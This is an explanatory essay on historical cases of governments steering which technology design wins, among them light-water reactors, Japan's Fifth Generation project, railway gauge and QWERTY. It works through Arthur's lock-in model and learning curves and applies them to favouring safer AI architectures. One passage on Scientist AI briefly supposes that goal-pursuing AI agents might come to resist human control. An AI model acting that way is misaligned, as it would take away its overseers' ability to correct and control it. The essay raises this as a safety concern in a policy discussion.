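# Historical precedents for deliberately steering which technological design wins, and what they suggest for AI architectures

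## What steering a technology means, and how to tell whether it worked

Most engineering problems have more than one workable solution. A nuclear power station can use ordinary water, heavy water or gas to carry heat out of its core, and a computer can follow rules a programmer wrote or patterns it learned from data. Governments, armed forces and research funders have often tried to decide which solution wins by buying one in bulk, subsidising it or outlawing its rivals, with mixed results.

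Two cases show the range of outcomes. The US Navy chose the light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water, for its submarines and paid for years of development. Light water therefore had a large head start when a market for civilian nuclear power appeared, and it came to dominate that market, although *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) classes it as inferior to other types. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry spent ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) on its Fifth Generation project between 1982 and 1992, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). The project built computers for logic programming, in which the programmer states facts and rules and the machine draws the inferences. By June 1992 the computer industry had taken a different direction and the government was offering the project's software free to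 anyone, according to a New York Times article reprinted in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* (Watkins).

Public money preceded dominance in one case but not in the other. We can't conclude from these facts alone that the money caused the dominance, since light water might have won without the Navy.

### Designs, dominance and lock-in

A design is one of several distinct technical ways of doing the same job. In computing, the most broadly different approaches, such as hand-written rules and learning from data, are usually called paradigms. In AI, architecture means the basic structure of a system together with how its developers train or program it. A design dominates when it accounts for most new adoption and its rivals survive only in niches. The leading design at any moment is the incumbent, and its rivals are challengers.

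Steering is deliberate funding, purchasing or regulation that changes which design dominates, whatever the steerer's motive. The Navy wanted submarines and had no need to set a standard for civilian power stations, but its spending counts as steering if it changed which design dominated them. Japan's project was only an attempt at steering, because it did not change which design dominated.

Three more terms help explain why an early push might have lasting effects. A design has increasing returns to adoption when it becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, perhaps because experience makes it cheaper to produce or because each user gains when others use the same thing. Path dependence means that the outcome depends on the order of early events. Lock-in means that new adopters choose the leading design even if they would otherwise prefer a rival.

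Douglas Puffert's survey of path dependence draws much of its evidence from railway gauge, the distance between the rails. The British engineer George Stephenson had worked with a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches on coal tramways near Newcastle, and he kept it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. Engineers have usually favoured broader gauges, but a new line gains a good deal from matching the track it connects to, so builders kept copying their neighbours. Over half of the world's railway routes now have Stephenson's gauge. His rivals for the Liverpool contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches, and if they had won, the world's trains might well be wider today.

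Some economists doubt that such accidents often do much damage. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1995 that people who can foresee a better outcome, and can coordinate, have every incentive to bring it about. For example, the owner of a better design can sell it below cost at first and recover the loss later. On this view, an inferior design survives only where switching would cost more than it is worth. Puffert replies that adopters of an unproven technology lack this foresight, which seems a fair answer for new technologies. Still, the objection applies to every story of successful steering, because a design that won with public help may have won because it was better.

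### Choosing a design and speeding up a field

Much technology policy does not steer in this sense. Some policies change when a capability arrives. Anders Sandberg writes in *Differential Technology Development* that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each brought their results forward, probably by a decade or more. Other policies cause delay. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a theoretical study of how fast society should scale up a risky new technology, treats a slower pace as a way to learn about the technology and gain time for laws and safeguards. A general speed limit of this kind slows every design in the field.

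Whether a policy favours one design depends on how one describes the job. A subsidy for solar power favours one design over coal and gas if the job is generating electricity, but it may be technology-neutral if the job is turning sunlight into current. A technology-neutral policy sets a result to be reached and lets any design qualify. Even such a policy may favour one design in practice, because where increasing returns are strong, money open to all designs tends to go to the one already ahead and widen its lead.

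The interventions that can tilt a contest between designs fall into six rough kinds:

- First purchases give a design customers before a commercial market exists, so that a government or armed force pays for its early faults and its makers gain experience that rivals lack.
- Demand subsidies are public money that makes buying a technology cheaper or more profitable, as opposed to money for research. They act through sales, which let producers expand and cut costs.
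- Mandates oblige firms to sell or use a design, or a minimum quantity of it, whatever their customers would have chosen.
- Bans take a rival off the market, while standards fix one set of specifications that everybody's equipment must meet.
- Single-design research programmes concentrate money and scientists on one approach, usually before anyone knows whether it is the best.
- Shared tests set competing teams the same task with the same scoring, so that researchers and funders can see which approach is ahead and move towards it.

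Some of these levers require more knowledge to use than others. A ministry that funds a single-design programme has to choose the design at the start, while the organiser of a shared test only has to choose the task. The choice of task can still favour one design.

### Three questions for every case

To judge an attempt at steering, we have to ask whether the favoured design came to dominate, whether it would have done so without the steering, and whether the outcome served the steerer's aim.

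Sales and installation records usually show whether a technology became dominant. The main mistake to avoid is confusing dominance with technical success. In his *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Wolfgang Bibel (1992) credited the Japanese researchers with showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software, and with very large gains from running many processors in parallel. They built all or much of what they set out to build, but the industry did not adopt their approach.

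It is much harder to tell whether a design would have won anyway, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the intervention. Increasing returns make the problem worse than usual, since a winner may be cheap today because it won. Cowan defines the superior technology as the one that would bring the greatest net benefit if it were the survivor. Nobody knows how large that benefit would have been for a design that engineers dropped early.

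Cost estimates made before one design pulled ahead give partial evidence of whether steering changed the outcome, because later learning has not yet affected them. If the favoured design already looked clearly cheapest, it may have needed no help. Often the estimates are too rough to tell. Those that Theodore Stern summarised in 1954, cited by Cowan, put light-water reactors near the bottom of a range from 6.4 to 10.3 mills (thousandths of a dollar) per kilowatt-hour, but Stern cautioned that even this gap might lie within the margin of uncertainty. The people who know enough to make such estimates also tend to work for one of the contenders.

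Comparing countries that chose differently is closer to an experiment. Spain runs trains on a gauge of its own, and Australia and Argentina each have three regional standards, so Stephenson's gauge was hardly a technical necessity. The survival of the Spanish gauge doesn't prove that it suits Spain, because the cost of conversion, which Puffert reports is estimated at $5 billion, has been enough to keep it in place. Such comparisons are limited because countries watch each other and buy from the same manufacturers, so their choices are not fully independent. Cowan describes how American orders for light-water reactors encouraged European buyers, while Europe's willingness to give up its own gas-cooled type reassured American utilities.

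A third source of evidence is what happened when support stopped. If adoption collapses, the design probably depended on the support. If the design keeps its position, the evidence is ambiguous, because a locked-in design and a plainly better one would both persist. Sometimes the incumbent was the design being supported. British railways hauled coal in small, antiquated wagons until the middle of the twentieth century, although by one estimate that Puffert reports, modern wagons and matching infrastructure would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent. The wagons belonged to many different owners, whom regulation protected at the railways' expense. Once the state had nationalised both the railways and the collieries, replacement followed quickly, which suggests that the old rules had kept the small wagons in use.

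It can remain unclear why a technology won even when the contest is well documented. In the video-recorder market of the 1970s and 1980s, JVC's VHS system beat Sony's Betamax. Liebowitz and Margolis attribute this to VHS's longer playing time, which buyers wanted. Other researchers found that suppliers and distributors increasingly backed VHS because they saw others backing it. Both accounts could be true, which would make it hard to determine how much VHS owed its victory to merit.

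A design can dominate without serving the steerer's aim, so the two should be judged separately. Cowan counts 13 nuclear vessels launched by the end of 1960 and 33 more under construction, so the choice of light water served the Navy's aim, whatever it did to civilian power. Japan's programme missed many of its goals but, according to the New York Times report, trained hundreds and perhaps thousands of engineers in advanced computer science. Aims also change. Sandberg suggests that the early backers of solar power worried mainly about fossil fuels running out, and that pollution and climate change became strong motives later.

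Success is especially hard to judge when the aim is safety, because people can adopt a protective device and still defeat its purpose. In the 1960s the United States began to equip nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks meant to reduce the risk of misuse. Sandberg notes that the armed forces resented the locks, took years to put them into practice, and may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

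### Why the question arises for AI

Some researchers argue that certain AI architectures would be safer than today's large neural networks, and that funders and governments should therefore favour them. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), all state-of-the-art general-purpose systems follow the deep-learning paradigm, in which developers train a large neural network on data. The paper points out that it is difficult to prove mathematically that such networks are safe, because they are highly non-linear models of often chaotic processes, such as human behaviour.

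In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose one challenger, Scientist AI, a system with no goals of its own. Its world model generates theories to explain data, and a second part answers questions by assigning probabilities to the possible answers. They contrast it with AI agents, which plan and act in pursuit of goals and might come to resist human control. They also expect Scientist AI to become safer with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution and more computation brings the system closer to it. These claims rest on argument, since the paper presents a research plan.

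Scientist AI is also a smaller departure than its name might suggest. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* observes that it would still use neural networks. It would drop the standard method of training them: prediction of huge amounts of text, then worked examples, then reinforcement learning from human ratings. Getting an industry to change its training method may be much easier than getting it to abandon neural networks.

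The general reasoning is older than these systems. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) argued that nobody can reliably prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people can affect how fast technologies develop and perhaps in what order. Bostrom, a philosopher, proposed to hold back dangerous technologies and to speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. Vaccines and antiviral drugs, for example, should come before new biological weapons. He called this differential technological development. (Sandberg credits the idea to Bostrom's book of 2014, but the 2002 paper already has it under that name.)

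The history of bans gives the premise some support. None of the bans Sandberg reviews was watertight. American export controls failed to contain strong encryption in the 1990s, largely because code spreads easily. Bans on human reproductive cloning have held, but Sandberg thinks that is because hardly anyone wants it.

In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) took low-emission energy as their model and named AI as a promising field for the approach. They distinguish safety, defensive and substitute technologies, and Sandberg gives examples. Carbon capture is a safety technology because it modifies the fossil-fuel plant itself. Seat belts are defensive because they limit the harm a car does without changing the basic car. Clean energy is a substitute because it delivers the same benefit with less risk. An AI architecture that displaced today's networks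 would also be a substitute, and it would have to win the market to reduce risk. But Scientist AI could be useful without becoming dominant, because Bengio and colleagues also want it to act as a guardrail that checks the actions an ordinary AI agent proposes and blocks the dangerous ones.

The approach depends on knowing which technologies are dangerous, and its advocates have not agreed on that. In 2002, Bostrom listed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) among the technologies especially worth promoting, because he thought it would help against other risks. Bengio and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle against building it as agents. Sandberg himself expects the approach to work less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict, and AI is one of the most general-purpose technologies.

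*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) doubts that faster work on defences would be enough, because defences would have to work in every relevant domain and some future weapons may be far easier to build than to stop. Substitutes have a different weakness, since anyone who prefers the riskier design can still use it.

Timing also makes steering difficult. Sandberg points to the Collingridge dilemma, in which the people affected by a technology are rarely aware of it when they could influence it most. Later, increasing returns may have locked the technology in, and Brian Arthur (1989) found in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily shift a locked-in technology.

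## How an early lead becomes dominance

Arthur's finding about taxes and subsidies comes from a small model of buyers choosing between two new designs. Arthur (1983) described the model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, six years before a journal published it. He writes in *Increasing Returns* that four leading journals rejected the paper during that time. The mathematics is simple enough to work through in full, and it quantifies the effect of an early push.

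### Two designs and two types of buyer

In the model, designs A and B compete to replace an obsolete technology. Buyers arrive one at a time, as their old equipment wears out. Each has to choose A or B on arrival and then keeps that choice. Half of the buyers, the R-types, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S-types, naturally prefer B. But both designs have increasing returns, so every buyer also gains from past adoption. The payoffs are:

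| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type buyer | aR + r·nA | bR + r·nB |
| S-type buyer | aS + s·nA | bS + s·nB |

Here nA and nB are the numbers of people who have already adopted designs A and B. The natural values are aR, bR, aS and bS, with aR > bR and bS > aS. The coefficients r and s measure how much each type values one more past adopter, and both are positive under increasing returns.

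Arthur imagines an observer who knows all of this except the order in which the buyers will arrive. To the observer, the next buyer is as likely to be an R as an S. Arthur calls the accidents of timing that decide the order "historical small events."

While neither design is far ahead, R-types buy A and S-types buy B. A's lead, nA − nB, therefore rises or falls by one with each sale, like the winnings of someone betting on coin tosses. Mathematicians call this a random walk. It goes on until one design is so far ahead that its popularity outweighs the other side's natural preference. An S-type switches to A once aS + s·nA is greater than bS + s·nB, which rearranges to:

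nA − nB > (bS − aS)/s

Once S-types switch to A, both types buy A and every sale adds to its lead. Similarly, R-types switch to B once A's lead falls below (bR − aR)/r, which is negative. These limits are called absorbing barriers because the random walk in A's lead cannot leave once it reaches one. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix on the model, defines nS as the first whole-number lead at which S-types switch to A, and nR as the first at which R-types switch to B.

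A's chance of winning follows from a short argument. Let P(x) be that chance when A's lead is x. The next sale takes the lead to x + 1 or x − 1 with equal probability, so P(x) is the average of P(x + 1) and P(x − 1). That can only hold at every step if P(x) rises in a straight line. It has to be 0 at nR, where B has won, and 1 at nS, where A has won, so:

P(x) = (x − nR)/(nS − nR)

(The appendix prints (nS − x)/(nS − nR) as A's chance. That is B's chance, since it falls to zero when A reaches its own winning barrier.)

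Suppose each past adopter adds 1 to a technology's value for both types of buyer, and each type values its natural favourite at 9.5 more than the alternative. The barriers are then +10 and −10. With no lead, A's chance of winning is 10/20, or 50%. A lead of 4 raises it to 70%, and a lead of 8 to 90%. From a level start, the contest lasts 100 sales on average, so a market that eventually serves millions could settle on one technology within its first few hundred customers.

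This result depends on increasing returns. Some technologies instead become more expensive as they spread, as hydroelectric power does when the good dam sites run out. Buyers then turn to whichever design is behind, the barriers push the walk back towards the middle, and the market ends up evenly divided whatever order the buyers arrive in.

Luck also matters less when one design suits more people. If a share p of buyers are R-types and q = 1 − p are S-types, A's chance becomes:

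P(x) = [1 − (q/p)^(x − nR)] / [1 − (q/p)^(nS − nR)]

With the same barriers and no early lead for either design, the design that 55% of buyers naturally prefer wins 88% of the time.

Arthur thought petrol cars might have beaten steam cars through this kind of luck. By his account, petrol gained its edge in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol models were temporarily better than the steam models. Manufacturers such as Ransom Olds then switched to petrol and increased its lead through volume production. Arthur cites a 1970 NASA study which concluded that a steam engine could weigh about the same as a conventional engine and cost no more in fuel. A comparison on paper, made seventy years later, is weak evidence that steam would have been the better choice, but it suggests the contest was closer than petrol's later dominance implies.

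### What a subsidy buys before and after lock-in

Now suppose that a government pays each buyer of A a subsidy of 4, the value of four past adopters. S-types then switch to A when it leads by 6 instead of 10, and R-types keep buying A until it trails by 14, so the barriers are now +6 and −14. If A and B start level, A's chance of winning is 14/20, or 70%. An unsubsidised lead of 4 would give A the same chance, because moving the starting point up by four has the same effect as moving both barriers down by four.

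The calculation also shows why it is hard to credit a policy with a win. With the subsidy, A wins seventy of a hundred such contests, but it would have won fifty of them anyway. If 55% of buyers already prefer A, the subsidy raises its chance of winning only from 88% to 96%, so nearly all of its wins would have happened without help. The same subsidy makes more difference to a design that only 45% prefer, raising its chance from 12% to 29%, though that design still usually loses.

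The government also has to keep paying for a while after A appears to have won. At a lead of 6 everybody buys A, but the S-types do so only because of the subsidy. If the subsidy ends then, the barriers return to +10 and −10, and A's chance of winning is 80%. If it continues for four more sales, A's lead reaches 10 and the subsidy is no longer needed.

A subsidy that starts late is less effective. If it begins when A trails by 10, just after B has locked in, A still has a 20% chance because the subsidy draws the R-types back. If it begins four sales later, A has no chance. Arthur therefore advises a government with a clear favourite to intervene in its favour from the outset.

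Once B has locked in, each sale of B increases the subsidy A needs. If B leads by L, an R-type will return to A only for a subsidy of more than L − 9.5, and an S-type will buy A only for more than L + 9.5. Winning back only the R-types leaves the outcome to chance again. To be sure of reversing the result, a government must pay every buyer the higher amount until A leads by 10. The payments add up to a little over (L + 10)²/2.

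| B's lead | Subsidy to win an R-type | Subsidy to win an S-type | Total cost of a certain reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 19.5 | 200 |
| 50 | 40.5 | 59.5 | 1,800 |
| 100 | 90.5 | 109.5 | 6,050 |

In this model, enough money can reverse lock-in. Reversing a lead just after it crosses the barrier costs little more than reversing it just before, but the cost then grows roughly with the square of the lead. Arthur's claim that taxes and subsidies fail after lock-in is about small ones.

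A government may want to keep both designs in use, as many do with road and rail. Arthur points out that this is hard to do with subsidies under increasing returns, because a small subsidy to the weaker design does nothing and one large enough to work can drive out the stronger design.

Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009), in *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories*, report a similar pattern in simulations. Lock-in usually survived even when the benefit of past adoption changed by orders of magnitude, and forcing a change tended to lock the market into the other design. They argue that escape requires a third force besides the market and the technology, such as political decision-making. Their equations show that such a force could unsettle a locked-in market, but they don't show which policies would do it.

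### Learning curves and the cost of catching up

Arthur's basic model gives every past adopter the same value, however many there have been. Gains from experience usually shrink as experience accumulates. The standard way to describe this is a learning curve, the regular fall in unit cost as cumulative production grows:

C(X) = C0 · (X/X0)^(−b)

X is the total number of units produced so far, C0 is the unit cost when that total was X0, and b sets how steep the curve is. The learning rate is the percentage by which unit cost falls each time X doubles, and it equals 1 − 2^(−b). A learning rate of 20% corresponds to a b of about 0.32.

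If a challenger costs twice as much as an incumbent whose cost stays fixed, it has to halve its cost to catch up. At a 20% learning rate, where each doubling of cumulative output cuts cost by 20%, this takes about 3.1 doublings (0.8^3.1 ≈ 0.5), so the challenger's cumulative output must reach 8.6 times its starting level. At a 10% learning rate, it takes about 6.6 doublings, or 96 times the starting level.

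Until then, somebody has to cover the difference in cost. If the challenger has made 1,000 units so far and the incumbent costs $1 a unit, the formula gives a total of about $2,100 with a 20% learning rate and about $15,800, more than seven times as much, with a 10% rate. The cost of subsidizing a challenger until it catches up therefore depends heavily on its learning rate, which nobody knows for certain in advance.

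The incumbent will probably keep improving too. If both designs have a 20% learning rate and the incumbent doubles its cumulative output in the meantime, the challenger needs 4.1 doublings, or about 17 times its starting output, to catch up. With equal learning rates, it never catches up if both cumulative totals grow by the same percentage each year. If the incumbent's learning rate is only 10% and it doubles its output once, the challenger needs about 12 times its starting output.

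A small challenger does have one advantage, because it needs fewer sales to double its cumulative output. Suppose the incumbent has made 100,000 units and the challenger 1,000. At a 20% learning rate, another 7,600 units would halve the challenger's cost but cut the incumbent's by only about 2%. In Arthur's basic model, an incumbent's lead in units protects it, but on a learning curve the ratio of the two totals matters more. A niche whose customers will pay extra for the challenger can be very valuable, because a few thousand sales there may amount to several doublings.

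Arthur recognised that his conclusion is weaker when the gains from experience diminish. If those gains run out, adopters' natural preferences again influence which design they choose, and the two designs can share the market.

The formula is also weak because it describes only a correlation between output and cost, which can arise in more than one way. Firms may learn to cut costs as they produce more, but cheaper products also sell more, and research or falling material prices can cut costs without any extra production. To the extent that these other causes explain the correlation, subsidised purchases will lower costs by less than the curve predicts.

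### When nobody knows which design is better

Arthur's model assumes that buyers know exactly what each design will give them, but buyers and governments often do not know this about a new technology. Cowan (1991), in *Tortoises and Hares*, therefore asked what would happen if a central authority controlled the whole sequence of choices but had to learn the merits of each design by trying it.

This is a version of the multi-armed bandit problem, named after an old term for slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown odds and learns about a machine only by playing it. Testing a doubtful machine uses up a turn the gambler could have played on the one that looks best. Cowan's version adds increasing returns, so each trial of a design improves it as well as reducing the uncertainty about it.

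Even without increasing returns, a careful planner can abandon the better design. Suppose an established design works in half of its trials, and a new design is equally likely to be good, working 70% of the time, or poor, working 30% of the time. Once the new design has three more failures than successes, the probability that it is good has fallen to about 7%, and a sensible planner may well drop it. But a good design will fall three behind at some point with probability (3/7)³, or about 8%. If the planner drops it then, there will be no further trials to reveal the mistake.

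A more patient planner could wait until the design was four failures behind, and would then wrongly reject a good one about 3% of the time. The risk never reaches zero, because a planner who values present results above distant ones will eventually stop testing. Increasing returns make the problem worse, because the established design keeps improving while the new one goes unused.

Cowan found that central control can raise the expected value of the whole process. One plausible reason is that private buyers have little incentive to run experiments whose lessons will mostly benefit later buyers. Even then, one design still comes to dominate, and it isn't necessarily the best one.

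Experience with one technology can keep a producer from switching to a better one, even without competitors. In *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology*, Jovanovic and Nyarko (1996) model a producer who becomes more skilled by using a technology and loses some of that skill on switching to another. Each technology limits how productive the producer can become, so long-run growth depends on switching. But bigger technological leaps lose more skill, and the prospect of a temporary fall in output may prevent the switch altogether. This suggests that a new technology has a better chance of displacing the incumbent if people can reuse most of their existing skills.

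### The dispute over avoidable mistakes

Whether any of this justifies intervention depends on what kind of mistake lock-in is. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish three degrees of path dependence:

- In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. Someone who happens to part their hair on the left may do so for life and lose nothing by it.
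- In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time. People may regret the outcome, but given what they knew they did not choose badly.
- In third-degree path dependence, the outcome is worse than one that people knew about, or could have known about, and could feasibly have reached. The costs of switching and of getting everyone to agree count against feasibility.

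Only the third degree of path dependence contradicts the standard economic view that markets find efficient outcomes. Liebowitz and Margolis think it is rare, and that writers on path dependence make it look common by treating the plausibility of the other two degrees as support for it.

Liebowitz and Margolis test the idea on an example from Arthur's published paper. The first adopter of technology A gets a payoff of 10 and the first adopter of B gets 4, but B's payoff rises faster as more people join. Buyers who look only at their own immediate payoff all choose A. If everyone's payoff depends on the final number of adopters, B is the better choice when there are more than thirty. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that buyers who knew this, and expected more than thirty adopters, could choose B. If payoffs depend only on the number of earlier adopters, everybody would prefer to go last,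 and it is unclear why anyone would adopt either technology.

Their solution to both problems is ownership. If A and B are two towns where firms benefit from having neighbours, a landowner can offer cheap leases to the first arrivals and recover the money through higher rents later. With 100 firms expected, the owner of town A could profitably spend up to 1,450 on attracting them, and the owner of town B up to 2,090. The owner of town B can therefore outbid the owner of town A, despite town B's worse start. The owner of a patented technology can do the same with low introductory prices. The wrong design can win only if somebody knows which design is better but fails to profit from that knowledge, and buyers know little beyond their own next payoff.

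This argument is convincing for products that somebody owns. Arthur explicitly excluded such products, assuming that anyone could use either technology and that nobody could manipulate their prices. The argument is much less convincing for a broad engineering approach that no single firm owns, because a firm that paid for its early development would share the benefits with its competitors.

The contest between VHS and Betamax gives Liebowitz and Margolis some support. Sony had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years before VHS arrived in the summer of 1977, yet VHS was outselling Betamax within months. Sony's head start was evidently too small to lock buyers in. But this is only one case, and buyers could see the main difference between the formats for themselves.

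The most famous disagreement concerns typewriters. Paul David argued in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) that the standard keyboard had survived because of when it was adopted, even though a better layout, Dvorak, was available. Liebowitz and Margolis disputed the history. The economist Deirdre McCloskey asked why, if Dvorak was really better, an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to switch.

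David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, calls this test circular. It assumes that a market failure would create a profit opportunity and that somebody would take it, so it rules out lasting market failures from the start. The most profitable choice for one company, given what everyone else already uses, may differ from the best choice for everyone together.

David also thinks the critics have put the burden of proof on the wrong side. Economic theory gives reasons to expect efficient outcomes only under certain conditions, and strong learning effects or network benefits violate them. Once a historian has shown that such effects were present, David argues, those who believe the market outcome was efficient must show that it was. He adds that looking only at today's keyboards would miss inefficiencies that people faced earlier, for example on manual typewriters.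 He also denies that path dependence matters only when it causes waste, since history may also determine which of several equally efficient outcomes occurs.

David's reply is convincing as a defence of historical research. When a technology's success helped to make it good, we have no good reason to presume that it was the best option. But that doesn't show that any particular loser was better. David doubts that full comparisons with the path not taken are practical, and prefers to look for branch points where a different choice was possible. A decisive buyer can create such a branch point for reasons unrelated to the later market, as the US Navy may have done with reactors.

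A government that spends money to correct a market's choice needs more than evidence that another design could have won. It is in effect making a third-degree claim, that a better design is available and worth the cost of switching. Cowan's planner shows how easily such a claim can be mistaken.

### When temporary support is enough

A profit-seeking owner cannot be expected to fix the problem in one common case, when the incumbent design harms third parties, for example through pollution. The owner of a cleaner design has no way to charge those people for the benefit, so the design that is better for society may be a poor investment.

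*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models an economy that makes its output from a dirty input and a clean one. Researchers can work on improving either. Research tends to go where it earns most, which is usually the more advanced sector with the larger market. The dirty sector starts ahead, so it attracts the research that keeps it ahead. Economists use the term "directed technical change" for the influence of profits and policy on which research gets done.

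Acemoglu and colleagues find that temporary taxes or subsidies are sufficient if the clean and dirty inputs are close enough substitutes. The policy redirects research until the clean technology is ahead, and after that researchers and buyers prefer it without support. The subsidy in Arthur's model could likewise end once A's lead was large enough. If the inputs are poor substitutes, the economy still needs the dirty one even when the clean one is highly developed, so support cannot simply stop.

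The best policy in the model combines a carbon tax with research subsidies. A tax could redirect research by itself, but it would have to be higher than the pollution alone justifies. In a 2009 version of the paper, Acemoglu and colleagues also found that regulation in the richer half of a two-region world might be enough to avoid disaster, again if the inputs were close substitutes. That is encouraging for a government that cannot persuade every other country to join, though the model is very simplified.

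A halfway technology can disrupt this process. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues examine the American shale gas boom in *Climate Change Directed Innovation and Energy Transition*. Cheap gas replaces coal and lowers emissions in the short run, but it also makes clean energy research less attractive, which can delay the move to zero carbon or prevent it permanently. Supporting the best available improvement on an incumbent may therefore keep a more distant challenger from ever catching up.

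Philippe Aghion and co-authors tested the basic mechanism on car-industry patents in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016). Firms that faced higher fuel prices, including taxes, patented more clean technologies (electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars) and fewer dirty ones (combustion engines). Firms with a history of clean patents also tended to produce more of them, and the same was true of dirty patents. Both findings fit the theory, but patents record research and not sales, so they cannot show whether a temporary fuel tax would have been enough to make electric cars dominant.

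## First purchases: how the light-water reactor became the standard

In the early 1950s nobody knew which kind of nuclear reactor would make the cheapest electricity, and American engineers alone were working on half a dozen. The US Navy bought one of them, the light-water reactor, for its submarines. By the end of the 1960s utilities in the United States and much of western Europe were ordering the same design for power stations. Cowan sees this as a real example of Arthur's model, in which a few early sales can decide which technology wins. Most of his account holds up, but his claim that an inferior design won is harder to establish.

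### Coolants and moderators

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Each split releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms and keep the reaction going. Newly released neutrons move too fast to do this efficiently, so most reactors contain a moderator, a material that slows them down. A coolant carries the heat out of the core to make steam for a turbine.

Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that splits easily. Whether that is enough to sustain a chain reaction depends on the moderator, the material that slows the neutrons. Ordinary water slows neutrons well but also absorbs some, so a light-water reactor needs enriched uranium, which has a higher share of uranium-235. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor that uses it can run on natural uranium, as can one that uses graphite.

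| Type | Moderator | Coolant | Usual early fuel | Main early backers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light water | Ordinary water | The same water | Enriched uranium | United States |
| Heavy water | Heavy water | Usually heavy water | Natural uranium | Canada |
| Gas graphite | Graphite | Carbon dioxide | Natural uranium | Britain, France |

Differences in fuel supply partly explain the national pattern. The American weapons programme had built large enrichment plants, while the other three countries had little or no enriched uranium to spare.

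Light-water reactors come in two types. In a pressurised-water reactor, high pressure keeps the cooling water liquid, and a separate loop of water absorbs its heat and turns to steam. In a boiling-water reactor, the water boils in the core and the steam drives the turbine directly. American engineers also tried cooling reactors with liquid sodium and organic liquids (hydrocarbons), and they built "homogeneous" reactors, in which the fuel is part of a circulating fluid.

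### From submarine to power station

A diesel submarine needs air for its engines, so it has to surface or put up a snorkel. After the war the Navy worked on better snorkels and on engines that reused their own exhaust. It also assigned Captain Hyman Rickover to develop a nuclear engine, which needs no air. Alvin Weinberg and his colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory suggested a pressurised-water reactor for two reasons, according to Touran (2020) in *Nuclear Reactor Development History*. Neutrons travel only a fifth as far in water as in graphite, so the core could be small enough for a submarine, and naval engineers already knew how to handle water. A small core matters much less on land, where there is room for a big one.

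The Navy paid for much more than the reactor core. Its contractors developed sealed pumps and valves, learned to weld thick stainless-steel pipe without cracks, and worked out how to cool a core in an emergency, all of which civilian plants need too. Weinberg and others thought Rickover should start with a cheap pilot model, but he was in a hurry and built a full-size prototype in Idaho while a shipyard in Connecticut was already building the submarine. The prototype started up in March 1953, and the *Nautilus* went to sea in January 1955.

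The naval programme also absorbed people and projects that might have led to other reactor designs. Argonne National Laboratory developed the water reactor with the help of engineers whose previous project, a gas-cooled power reactor, had just lost its funding. In April 1950 the Navy took over a sodium-cooled reactor that General Electric was designing for the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear technology. According to Touran, that reactor was originally meant to be the world's first economic civilian power plant. By then the work had proved harder than expected, and relations with the Soviet Union were getting worse.

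Light water reached the civilian market through a naval project. Rickover was developing a larger water reactor for an aircraft carrier when the Eisenhower administration cut off the money in 1953. He proposed turning the project into a power station, which would at least produce useful information if the carrier project were revived. Cowan describes this as a fallback, since Rickover did not want to give up the carrier. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted more research before anyone built a power station, but it lost the argument.

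The station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. It ran successfully but cost about ten times as much to build as an equivalent fossil-fuel plant. Its engineers had trouble with metal fuels and discovered that uranium oxide worked surprisingly well. Yankee Rowe, a 110-megawatt station funded by a group of New England utilities, used oxide fuel from its start in 1961 and cost 23% less to build than projected.

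By Cowan's count, the Navy's two main reactor contractors, Westinghouse and General Electric, had also finished or started eight power reactors in the United States and Europe by the end of 1960. A third supplier, Combustion Engineering, had entered the light-water business through a Navy submarine contract. No rival design had nearly as many experienced builders.

### Export aid and fixed prices

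American foreign policy gave light water its next push. In the late 1950s six western European countries set up Euratom, a joint nuclear energy organisation. France was the only member with a home-grown reactor design, gas graphite, and saw Euratom partly as a way to get the others to adopt it. But under a 1958 agreement with Euratom, American aid applied only to reactor types already tested in the United States, which in practice meant light water. The agreement gave General Electric, Westinghouse and their European subsidiaries considerable help.

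In the United States, manufacturers feared the cost of an accident. *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), a history written for the US Department of Energy, reports that both big manufacturers told Congress they were unwilling to sell commercial reactors without protection. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the liability of plant owners. By the study's lowest estimate, the cap was worth about $14 billion up to 2005 in 2010 dollars, compared with $12.7 billion of known Commission spending on civilian reactor research between 1954 and 1972. The cap applied to every design, but it most helped companies that had a reactor ready to sell.

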